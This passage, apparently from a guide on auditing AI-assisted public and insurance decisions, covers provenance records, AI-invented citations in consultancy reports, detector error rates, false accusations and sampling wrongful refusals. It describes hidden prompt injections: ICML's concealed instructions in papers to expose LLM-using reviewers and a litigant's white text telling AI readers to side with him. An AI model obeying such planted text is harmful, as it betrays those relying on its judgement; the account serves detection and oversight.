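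A document's version history is weaker evidence. If six hundred words appear in one second, they came from somewhere else, but the source may have been the caseworker's own notes.

An empty log from the employer's AI tool doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the log misses much of what staff do with AI. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer. Web logs can show that staff visited a public tool, but not what they used it for. For example, the Victorian regulator found only that almost 900 employees of the department had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023.

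The record must also identify which version was sent. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida appeal, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. A lawyer told the court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and removed them, but that the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Hopkins, who works on risk in the British public sector, wants each approval tied to a specific version, because otherwise a claimant could receive a different text from the one the reviewer approved.

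In 2026, organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) obtained unusually strong evidence that some reviewers who had agreed to work without language models had used them. The organisers hid an instruction in each submitted paper, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to put two particular phrases into its review. They chose the phrases at random from a very long list, so both were very unlikely to appear by chance. In March they announced that, after checking the flagged reviews by hand, they had rejected 497 papers by reviewers caught this way.

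This method is good at proving that a reviewer gave the file to a model and used its answer. It misses anyone who noticed the odd phrases and deleted them, and it can't show whether the reviewer had also read the paper. The penalty, rejection of a paper, also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

A benefits agency should be wary of copying the technique in live cases, because hidden instructions would also reach the software that it uses legitimately. Hopkins describes a litigant who tried something similar in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*. His filing contained tiny white text instructing any AI system that read it to agree with him. The text had no effect because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the case.

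### Tracing sources outside the document

Careful reading alone is a poor way to find invented sources. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found more than 100 invented citations in at least 53 accepted papers, each of which three or more reviewers had already seen.

Reviewers can catch undeclared machine work by looking outside the document for the thing it refers to. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a court case that Hopkins describes, one side filed AI-generated transcripts that carried a real court transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Hopkins notes that nobody detected this by studying the documents more closely. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber, who had neither made nor certified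 the documents.

The discrepancies proved that the transcripts were inaccurate, but a tired human transcriber could have made the same errors. Only the transcriber's answer proved that the transcripts had been misattributed. When a file contains a medical opinion or a colleague's assessment, an agency can likewise ask the named person whether they wrote it.

People whose names appear in false references can also report them. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the reference as his own. In Deloitte's case, another academic at the supposed author's university noticed the nonexistent book. But an organisation can't count on the right person noticing. Naddaf and Quill report an analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of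 publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references.

GPTZero found the KPMG case through a systematic automated search, which picked out the firm's October 2025 report on customer experience and "agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. GPTZero staff then tried to match each of the report's 45 citations to a real source. *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists five that pointed accurately to a source, 28 with paraphrased or false details, and 12 too vague to identify.

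The investigators also tested whether 33 of the sources supported the claims attached to them. Combining their two sets of verdicts gives this result:

| | Source supports claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 accurate citations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 citations with false details | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The numbers are small, but they show why checking that a source exists is not enough. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the faulty ones led to a source that fully supported theirs. For example, KPMG cited a genuine article about the bank UBS for independent AI behaviour that the article did not describe. A 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company, cited for a claim about AI agents, did not mention AI.

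Another check was to ask the organisations that KPMG had described. UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that the claims about them were untrue, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG removed the report and told reporters that it was reviewing the circumstances, as City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* records. (KPMG was also a partner in the Melbourne survey of careless AI use.)

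GPTZero suspects that an AI referencing tool was used, because a person would not so consistently paraphrase titles or mistake an article's subject for its author. The inference is reasonable, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

The instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* on PwC Middle East covers four reports from 2024 to 2026. A web address in one of them ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The tag is good evidence that somebody took the link from ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the sentence next to it.

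Tracing the sources revealed more serious faults than the tag. One report named four governments as users of a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the pages it cited mentioned the product. Another said China had 13 million public charging points, but the cited source gave 3.58 million. GPTZero noticed that 13 million was the number of electric cars sold there. Across all four reports, only four citations met GPTZero's definition of an invented reference, so a check for nonexistent sources would have missed most of the errors. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" but did not explain the errors, according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*.

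The Accenture case shows the limits of this kind of check. GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers: 15 of 89 in an agriculture report that Accenture's African arm produced with IE University, and 16 of 156 in two papers that Accenture researchers had posted online. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) overstates the evidence. According to the article itself, GPTZero's definition includes real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author, and the two online papers were not official Accenture publications.

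Accenture told the Financial Times that its review of the agriculture report had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but it would not explain how it had reached that conclusion. The errors alone can't show whether AI caused them. Toby Murray, quoted in Tech Times UK, points out that ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar make mistakes too. Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, warns that using a language model merely to repair the code of a bibliography can produce invented references, in which case AI would have caused the errors in a report that people had written.

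A false source needs correcting whatever caused it, but the cause affects what to check next. A reviewer can just correct a mistyped year, but if a model supplied the reference, the reviewer should check everything else that came from the same model. A provenance record would probably settle Accenture's case quickly. Without one, outsiders must choose between a detection company's inference and an unexplained denial.

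### Questioning the author

After tracing the sources, a reviewer can ask the person who signed where they found a source, which passage supports the claim, what evidence pointed the other way and why they gave it less weight. "Did you use AI?" is the weakest question, because it invites a denial and the answer may be hard to test. In the invented disability claim, a reviewer might ask the caseworker what the hospital letter said. A caseworker who had read the file would answer that there was no letter in it, and might add that this seemed odd for someone with that diagnosis.

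Such questions are good at exposing unchecked work, but much less good at establishing who wrote it. A caseworker who can't explain the central reason for a refusal should not have signed it, whoever wrote the words. However, a caseworker who wrote every sentence may remember none of it six months and 400 files later, while another who closely studied a machine-written draft may be able to defend every line. The second has still broken a declaration rule, but the claimant has had a properly considered decision.

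The conversation should happen soon after the decision, with the file open, and begin with a question about the work. Anxious people and people working in a second language can answer badly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If the reviewer already suspects misconduct, they should tell the author before the author answers.

### Detection software

Detection software estimates whether a text resembles the output of language models. It is quick and needs no cooperation from the author, so organisations are tempted to start with it. How far they can rely on a flag depends on how common undeclared machine work is.

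Suppose staff declare that they used no AI in 1,000 documents, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% checks them all. If 20% of the documents are undeclared machine work, the detector flags 180 of those 200, and wrongly flags 16 of the 800 that people wrote themselves. If only 2% are undeclared machine work, it flags 18 of those 20, and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980.

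| Undeclared machine work | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 180 | 16 | 20 | 92% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 18 | About 20 | 2 | About 48% |

With the same tool and settings, about nine in ten flags are correct in one office and fewer than half in another. This makes the surveys easy to misuse. A manager who puts WalkMe's 32.5% into the calculation will think the flags are highly reliable, but that figure is the share of people who have ever passed off AI work, and the calculation needs the share of documents that contain it.

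The 2% in the example is realistic for some tools. In 2024 Businessweek ran two leading detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 university application essays from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them, or five to ten essays (Bloomberg, *Do AI Detectors Work*). But *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one commercial detector, Pangram, could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing much sensitivity. At that rate, the second office in the example would have about five wrong flags instead of 20.

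A detector's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. Those detectors are now old, and their error rate should not be applied to current ones. But an organisation with many staff who write in a second language should test for the same problem before using any detector.

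An agency can adapt Businessweek's method to measure a detector's false-positive rate. Decision letters from before late 2022 are almost certainly human work, so any that the detector flags can be counted as false positives. These letters also contain the standard phrases and stiff official prose that might cause false positives. The sample has to be fairly large, because a detector that flags none of 300 old letters could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%. Sensitivity needs a separate test on recent machine drafts, some of them edited by staff, because models change and people revise what they paste.

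Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine wrote the text, not whether the author had permission, had declared the use elsewhere or had checked the result. A detector's score also depends on which parts of a document it analyses. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that PwC's report on Citizen Pulse was entirely AI-generated, and 100% once the investigators left out the references and other end matter. GPTZero regards the match between high scores and false claims in its investigations as proof that its tools are accurate. But it used those tools to choose which reports to investigate, and nobody outside the firms knows how their staff wrote them. GPTZero acknowledges that its detection tools don't provide definitive proof.

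An organisation should treat a detector's flag only as a reason to trace the document's sources, read its provenance record and question the author. Running a second detector adds little, since both may react to the same formulaic style. If the three checks turn up nothing, the organisation should drop the matter and delete the flag from the employee's record.

### False accusations

A check fails when it leads an organisation to accuse someone who wrote their own work, and the organisation should count these failures in its results along with the machine work it missed. Australian Catholic University shows how much harm false accusations can do. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but said it had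 dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her academic record read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. The university asked accused students for evidence such as handwritten notes and internet search histories. It had been using an AI detector from the software company Turnitin, and it abandoned the tool in March 2025.

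Neither dismissing nor upholding a case proves whether the student used AI. But the university imposed a serious penalty before reaching any finding, and it left students to prove their innocence with records that nobody had told them to keep. After being falsely flagged, Moira Olmsted, an American student in Bloomberg's article, recorded her screen while she studied. An employer that routinely keeps provenance records spares honest staff from doing this, and can use those records to clear someone who is falsely accused as well as to expose a false declaration.

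An employer should give staff written notice before drawing any conclusion. The notice should identify the document, the passages in question and the rule they may have broken. It should also specify whether the suspicion is of undeclared, forbidden or unchecked use, since an employee can't answer a general charge of "using AI". The employer should leave pay, duties and references unchanged in the meantime, unless there is an immediate risk such as a continuing leak of personal data.

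The employee should see all the evidence, including the detector's name, score and measured error rate if a detector flag started the inquiry. A detector score should never be enough for a finding, and an invented citation should not be enough to find that AI wrote the text. The employer has to prove its case, and an employee's refusal to hand over a private browsing history is not an admission.

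Staff need a chance to explain early enough to affect the result. They also need time to find drafts and, if they wish, to bring a colleague or union representative. They may have used dictation or translation software because of a disability or because they work in a second language. They may also have copied from a template that a detector wrongly flags as machine prose. An explanation may also reveal a fault in the employer's rules, such as two managers giving opposite instructions about the same tool. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 51% of workers reported conflicting guidance on when and how to use AI.

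An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first finding and can reverse it. If the appeal succeeds, the employer should correct the personnel file and tell everyone who heard the accusation that it was wrong.

The claimant should not have to wait for the inquiry into the caseworker to finish. When there is good reason to think that nobody checked the reasons for a refusal, a reviewer can examine the decision again straight away, whatever the inquiry later concludes.

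## Finding eligible people who were wrongly refused

Many wrongful refusals prompt no complaint, so an organisation has to look for them. Appeals are easy to collect and end in a clear result, but recent American figures on nursing care show how little they reveal about people who never object.

### The nursing-care study

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Most require approval ("prior authorization") before a patient leaves hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which gives short-term nursing and therapy. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined the requests that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers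 appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

The 19 insurers cover 86% of people in such plans, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, also says that an appeal took six days on average, and that the patient typically waits in a hospital bed during that time.

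One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. naviHealth belongs to the parent company of UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest insurers in the study.

LeadingAge says that naviHealth uses an algorithm, and treats the 97% as the algorithm's error rate. The evidence doesn't support that, because HHS OIG's summary divides refusals by insurer, contractor and whether the patient already lived in a nursing home, but doesn't identify which ones involved an algorithm. The 97% is also close to the overall figure of 95%, so insurers must have overturned most of the other appealed refusals too.

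In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare to ask which AI and predictive tools it uses and whether it still prohibits using them to make final refusals. Insurers had told the subcommittee that people made every final refusal, but the senators replied that an earlier investigation had documented ways staff may have felt pressure to follow a tool's recommendation. An insurer could settle much of this dispute by recording, for each request, the tool's recommendation, whether the clinician saw it before deciding, and the clinician's decision.

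### What an overturned refusal means

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objects that the study gives no reasons for the refusals. Some may have been administrative, such as those for a missing document, and appeals often succeed because the provider's office has since supplied it (Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* summarises the reply). This is a fair objection to blaming the insurers for every overturned refusal, but a weaker one to counting those refusals as exclusion errors. If a patient met the rules but the hospital forgot to attach the therapy notes, the refusal still shut out someone who was entitled to care, even if the insurer correctly judged the papers it received.

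Other overturned refusals may not be exclusion errors. A patient's condition can worsen between the refusal and the appeal, so that both decisions were right when the insurer made them. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) also suggests a tactical reason for overturning refusals. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public star rating. Because there are few appeals, the insurer may find it cheaper to concede. UnitedHealthcare overturned 99.7% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing, which could come from very poor first decisions or from a habit of conceding.

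Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposes that insurers should have to explain each reversal (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). Any organisation can do this by giving each reversal one of four codes: the original file already supported the claim, new documents proved facts that were already true when the claim was refused, the facts changed after the refusal, or the organisation conceded without deciding the claim. The first two are exclusion errors, but they need different fixes.

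### How little appeals reveal

Here are the study's percentages applied to 100,000 requests:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Refused | 12,000 |
| Refused and appealed | 2,160 |
| Appealed and overturned | 2,052 |
| Appealed and upheld | 108 |
| Refused and never appealed | 9,840 |

Assume for now that every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. The share of the 12,000 refusals that were wrong could then be anywhere from 17% (2,052), if all 9,840 people who never appealed were correctly refused, to 99% (11,892), if all of them were entitled to care. The true figure could even be below 17% if some refusals were overturned as tactical concessions.

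A lower overturn rate is no more informative. KFF also gives the inspector general's figures for two more expensive kinds of care, and the same calculation produces these limits:

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals overturned | Possible share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
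| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The ranges for skilled nursing and long-term hospitals overlap almost entirely. Refusals for skilled nursing may have been far less reliable, but a manager couldn't conclude that from their higher overturn rate alone.

People who appeal probably differ from those who don't, and the differences push in opposite directions, which makes it harder to guess where in the range the truth lies. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make unappealed refusals sounder than appealed ones. But Yaver points out that older people in cognitive decline are especially badly placed to appeal, and they may need nursing care more than most. AMA's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren't there more?* reports that many doctors lack the staff and time to appeal for their patients, which has nothing to do with whether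 those patients were entitled to treatment.

Independent appeals remove the insurer's tactical motive, but they still cover only people who appeal. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts* reports that outside reviewers in New York overturned 46.7% of 51,394 refusals between 2019 and 2025. Outside review was the third stage of the process, so everyone counted had already persisted through two others. The study lacked data on all refusals in the state, so the number of wrong refusals couldn't be calculated.

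Earlier Medicare figures show that an overturn rate can be far from the error rate. Insurers overturned 75% of appealed refusals in 2014–16, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018). But when outside experts examined a random sample of prior authorization refusals from June 2019 for the inspector general, only 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules (HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022)). The years differ, and the 75% includes refusals to pay for treatment already given, but these differences hardly explain so large a gap.

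Counting only successful appeals, by contrast, underestimates the number of errors. In 2018 insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests and overturned 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, less than 6%. The random sample a year later suggests the true share of wrong refusals was about twice that.

### What a random sample adds

Suppose the insurer picks 400 of the 9,840 unappealed refusals at random, examines each properly and finds that 120, or 30%, were wrong. The error rate among all 9,840 could be somewhat higher or lower by chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* from a sample of *n* cases is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 4.5 percentage points either way.

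Thirty per cent of 9,840 is 2,952. Adding the 2,052 overturned on appeal gives about 5,000 wrong refusals, or 42% of the 12,000. With the margin included, the range is 38% to 45%. Checking 400 files has narrowed the range from 82 percentage points to about seven.

The insurer should also test the other two groups, because the calculation still assumes that appeals always reach the right result. It could examine all 108 upheld refusals and about 100 of the overturned ones. The 4.5-point margin also doesn't account for reviewers' own mistakes, which need a separate correction.

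A random sample of refusals may contain no errors even when some people were wrongly refused. If 1% of refusals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An organisation that finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit. If 60 cases contain no errors, the rate is probably below 5%. At a rate of 1%, 12,000 refusals would include 120 wrongful ones.

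The rule works only for cases chosen at random, so it doesn't apply to three hundred files that a manager picked as typical or that passed an earlier quality check.

### Drawing and examining the sample

The population to be sampled should include every case in a fixed period that ended with someone not getting what they asked for, however the computer system records the outcome. This includes closures for missing papers and withdrawals, since a claimant may have withdrawn after an official or a chatbot wrongly said that the claim would fail. The organisation should draw the sample soon after the decisions and record any appeals later, because waiting for the appeal deadline would leave wrongly refused people without help for longer.

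**Divide it into groups.** Sampling each kind of ending separately ("stratifying") ensures that a small group with many errors gets enough cases. The results then need weighting. The invented benefits agency from earlier refuses 10,000 new claims a week and closes 2,000 as incomplete. Suppose reviewers open 200 files from each group:

| Group | Cases a week | Files opened | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
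|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 500 |
| Closed as incomplete | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |

The correct estimate is 1,100 errors in 12,000 cases, or about 9%. Adding the sampled files together gives 70 in 400, or 17.5%, which is too high because closures make up half the sample but only a sixth of the cases. The table also shows that closures wrongly shut out more people than refusals do, so an agency that sampled only formal refusals would miss more than half of the people wrongly shut out.

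**Reviewers need the full file.** This includes the original documents, the correspondence and any records held elsewhere, as well as whatever the software read. In the 2022 study, one insurer had refused a patient's Botox injections for lack of information about earlier use of the drug, although it already had the records. A reviewer who read only the insurer's reasons would have seen nothing wrong with them.

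Reviewers can find wrongful refusals by deciding refused cases again, as HHS OIG did. Its coding experts checked each file against the coverage rules and sent cases that depended on medical need to a physician. If the physician thought the treatment was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three discussed the case. This protected insurers from a single lenient physician, but a physician who agreed with the refusal could usually close the case alone, so the 13% figure may be slightly low. An organisation copying the method should also send a second reviewer some of the refusals that the first reviewer agreed with.

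Reviewers must also know which rules they are applying. One insurer refused a 76-year-old a walking frame because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the panel judged the frame necessary. But official guidance on insurers' own clinical criteria was too vague for the inspector general to determine whether refusals like this were allowed. The inspector general therefore reported how many refused requests met Medicare's rules, but not how many refusals broke the insurers' obligations.

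**Reviewers should contact the person when the file contains little information.** The 2022 study relied on records that insurers supplied, and its reviewers could not check whether they were complete. In the invented disability claim, such a review would confirm the refusal because the hospital letter was never in the file. A reviewer could find the letter by phoning the claimant to ask which hospital treated them and under what name.

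Some people won't reply, but the agency should still count them in the results, since illness or a change of address may explain both why they didn't reply and why they were refused. If 400 files include 120 wrong refusals, 240 correct ones and 40 that can't be resolved, the agency should report that between 30% and 40% of the refusals were wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

Reviewing a sample can also help find people outside it who were wrongly refused. In one of the inspector general's 500 cases, software selected the wrong tax number for a physical therapist's practice and rejected the payment request. The insurer then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests. Anyone in the sample who was wrongly refused should receive a new decision and any repayment due.

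### Two American programmes that already check refusals

US states check samples of cases in which they refused or stopped food aid under SNAP, and the federal government publishes the results as a "case and procedural error rate". USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81% for fiscal year 2024, and state rates from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

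Some of the 44% of households may have been ineligible. Martin and colleagues explained that the 2022 rate includes cases where the state failed to give proper notice, so a household whose income was too high could be correctly refused but still counted because its letter was defective. A defective letter is a serious failing because it may stop someone from appealing, but the published rate combines these cases with wrongful refusals, so it cannot show how many people missed out on food aid.

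Unemployment insurance has a better check. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes a Department of Labor programme that randomly samples denied claims in every state. The programme groups denials by the issue behind them: too few past wages or hours, the reason the person left work, or continuing requirements such as looking for a job. Investigators examine at least 150 cases of each kind per state each year. They start from the case file but also conduct new interviews and gather new evidence.

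The programme publishes separate rates for denials with any error and for improper denials, where the error led to the wrong result. In 2023, 97.45% of California's denials over past wages contained an error, but 25.58% were improper. Most of the errors concerned a second test, based on more recent wages, that many states must apply when a worker fails the first. California often mishandled that test for people who would have failed it anyway.

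Nationally, 11.26% of wage-related denials in 2023 were improper, or about 161,000 of the 1.43 million that the programme estimates. Georgia's rate was 34.81%, and nearly all of its errors involved incorrect wage records, which suggests that the state should look at the information employers supply before retraining the officials who decide claims. However, a state that measures a rate of 11% from about 150 cases could easily have a true rate anywhere from 6% to 16%, so small changes from year to year are weak evidence of a real change.

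A third figure, the adjusted rate, leaves out improper denials that the state had already corrected, on appeal or by itself, before the investigators arrived. Comparing it with the full rate shows what share of wrongful denials the state corrects without the investigators. A specimen of the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates Report* gives an imaginary state an improper rate of 12.01% for wage-related denials and an adjusted rate of 11.00%. That state's appeals and corrections would be catching only about one wrongful denial in 12.

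The unemployment check is also incomplete, because it leaves out withdrawn claims and examines only the ground on which the state denied each claim. A worker wrongly denied over past wages may still have been ineligible for leaving a job without good cause, so an improper denial does not always mean that the state owed money.

Neither programme gives wrongful refusals the same weight as wrongful payments. This is clearest in food aid. In June 2026, USDA announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, above the 6% threshold set by Congress (USDA, 2026). The rate includes households that received too much or too little, including some that should have received nothing, but not eligible households that the state turned away. From 2028, states with high payment error rates may have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and the 2025 figures are the first that could determine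 their share (Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data that could determine states' share*). All but ten states were above the threshold.

Suppose a state has 1,000 doubtful applications, 700 of them from eligible households. Approving them all creates 300 payment errors, which can cost the state money. Refusing them all creates no payment errors but 700 wrongful refusals, which count only towards a separate error rate that doesn't affect the state's share of costs. No official would refuse all 1,000, but demanding one more payslip, or using a stricter setting in the software that flags doubtful cases, moves the state closer to doing so.

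In unemployment insurance, the official improper payment rate covers overpayments and underpayments, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. It leaves out people who were wrongly denied any payment, and the denied-claims reports give no dollar figure for what they lost. The best estimate O'Rourke cites comes from a 1998 pilot study, which put the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits. An organisation that sets targets for staff or suppliers should report improper payments and wrongful denials together, in people and in money, and should not reward a fall in one without checking the other.

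### People who never reach a decision

A sample of refusals can't include anyone whom software removed before the organisation recorded a decision. Job applicants are the most familiar example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, without being hired. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

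In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that the age discrimination claim could go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to people scored or screened by HiredScore, a newer Workday product, and ordered the company to identify the customers who had turned on those features. Neither order decided whether the software had wrongly rejected Mobley or anyone else.

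As the dispute over HiredScore shows, no one can tell from an application and a rejection email whether software ranked the person, whether the employer had turned that function on, or whether a recruiter ever opened the application. For each applicant, the employer needs to keep the application as submitted, the version and settings of the tool, the score or rule that removed the person, the time, and the name of anyone who looked. The employer's contract with the supplier should require the supplier to provide these records, because afterwards the supplier may hold the only copy.

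With these records, an employer can sample the applicants it never considered. In the earlier example, software passed 50 of 1,000 applicants to a recruiter and rejected 950. Suppose recruiters read 100 of the 950 applications, mixed with some from the shortlist and with the scores hidden, and judge eight of the 100 rejected applicants to be as good as the people shortlisted. That suggests about 76 such people among the 950, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 40 to 140.

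An employer with one vacancy has to turn down good candidates, so not all of the 76 are exclusion errors. Rejecting a good candidate is an exclusion error if the software applied a requirement the job did not have, or if the employer had promised an interview to everyone who met the published criteria. Reviewers should therefore compare each rejected application with the written criteria before comparing it with the shortlist.

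People also drop out before a benefits agency makes a decision. Some start an online form and stop at a question they can't answer, and others ask a chatbot whether they qualify and never return. The agency can find them if it keeps unfinished forms, the last page each person reached, the chatbot's answers and, with permission, a phone number. Reviewers can then call a random sample of these people and help them finish their claims.

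The hardest people to find are those who were due something but were never invited to apply or assessed for it. In unemployment insurance, for example, some states' laws provide for a second wage test, but O'Rourke reports that only 39.16% of people denied over past wages in those states received a determination under it. Many of the others would have failed, but nobody can tell which ones without the test.

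Finding eligible people who were wrongly left out requires a list from outside the programme. Suppose an agency uses software to decide whom to tell about a heating grant. Of 50,000 people on a register for other low-income benefits, it wrote to 20,000 and left out 30,000. The agency contacts 500 people chosen at random from those left out and finds that 60 qualify. That is 12%, which suggests that about 3,600 of the 30,000 qualify, give or take 850. The agency would have found none of them by checking only the 20,000 letters or the grants that followed.

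Matching registers intrudes on people's privacy, and an agency may need specific legal authority to do it. It can limit the intrusion by matching only the fields that determine eligibility, deleting the results for people who don't qualify, and never using the exercise to look for overpayments. People have good reason not to answer the agency's call if they fear they could lose another benefit by doing so.

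## How a reviewer should examine a single case

However an organisation picks its cases, each one ends up with a person who has to decide whether the software got it right. The easiest thing for that person to do is to read the software's reasons, find them sensible and sign. A fixed order of work makes that less likely:

1. Read the original evidence.
2. Record a provisional judgement before seeing the machine's output.
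3. Compare the two.
4. Check what the output left out.
5. Verify the decisive facts outside the file.
6. Give reasons, whether or not the decision agrees with the software.
7. Approve one identified version.

The first step has the best evidence. In a non-randomised field study of child-welfare screening, workers who could see the correct records compensated for faulty scores. The other six steps rest mainly on the practice of auditors, investigators and lawyers. Three large experiments published since 2024 measured how professionals respond to software or to work credited to it, but none tested the effect of having people commit to a judgement first.

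### One refusal, from first reading to decision

In the invented disability claim discussed earlier, software refused the benefit for lack of medical evidence, a caseworker signed the software's reasons, and the hospital letter stayed in the archive under the claimant's former surname. The claimant never appealed, but the agency has drawn the file in its random sample. In this example, the benefit has two parts, one for people who can't walk 50 metres on most days and one for people who need help with washing or dressing on most days. For either part, the difficulty must be likely to last a year.

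The reviewer reads the claim form and the letters before any summary, because a summary already reflects a choice about what matters. The claimant has written on the form that they can't get to the end of the street since "my operation in March", and that they wash and dress alone "except on bad days". The file also contains a pharmacy list and two letters about a change of address, but no record of the operation.

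Before looking at the score or the draft reasons, the reviewer writes down a provisional judgement on each part of the claim and what would change it. The form needs a "can't decide yet" option alongside "award" and "refuse". Without it, a reviewer with little evidence on file will tend to refuse, repeating the software's mistake.

The case system can help by keeping the software's output on a separate screen that opens only after the reviewer has saved a judgement. But a reviewer who receives only refusals still knows the software's answer before reading the first page, which is another reason to mix some approvals into the queue.

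The reviewer then opens the output and sets the two side by side:

| Part of the claim | Reviewer's first judgement | Software's output |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Can't decide yet: the form mentions an operation, but the file has no record of it | Refuse: no medical evidence |
| Washing and dressing | Probably refuse: the claimant needs help only "on bad days" | Refuse: no medical evidence |

Any reviewer would look into the disagreement about walking. The problem with washing and dressing is easier to miss because both answers lean towards refusal. But the software's reason is bad, since the rule is about how often the claimant needs help, and a missing hospital letter doesn't show that.

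At this point the reviewer also opens the provenance record. Apart from one phrase, the reasons above the caseworker's signature match the software's draft, and the caseworker did not declare using it. The reviewer corrects the record to show who wrote what and refers the missing declaration to whoever handles such cases, without delaying the claim.

To check for omissions, the reviewer starts from the rules, because even a close reading of the output can't reveal what is missing from it. The reviewer lists every fact that the rules require, notes which document supplies each one, and compares the documents the software received with those the agency holds. Hopkins adds that reviewers need to know when a file contains hidden text of the kind described earlier. They could find it by reading the plain text that the software extracted from each document, which would also show when a bad scan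 had lost half a page. In this claim, no document covers the operation and nobody has asked about it.

The reviewer can't verify everything outside the file, so should pick the facts that would change the result if wrong. In this case, those are the hospital's findings and how often the claimant has bad days. The reviewer phones the claimant and asks open questions ("How do you manage with washing?"), because people tend to give the answer a leading question suggests. The claimant needs help about one day a week, and had the operation under a former surname.

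A search under that name brings up the letter, in which the surgeon expects the claimant to be unable to walk more than 30 metres for about 18 months. The reviewer checks that the letter is about the same person and finds that the date of birth and patient number match. The hospital sent the letter directly to the agency, so there is little reason to doubt that it is genuine. If someone else had supplied a copy, the reviewer could phone the hospital to confirm it, using a number found somewhere other than the letter.

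The reviewer awards the walking part and refuses the washing part. Here are two ways of recording the refusal:

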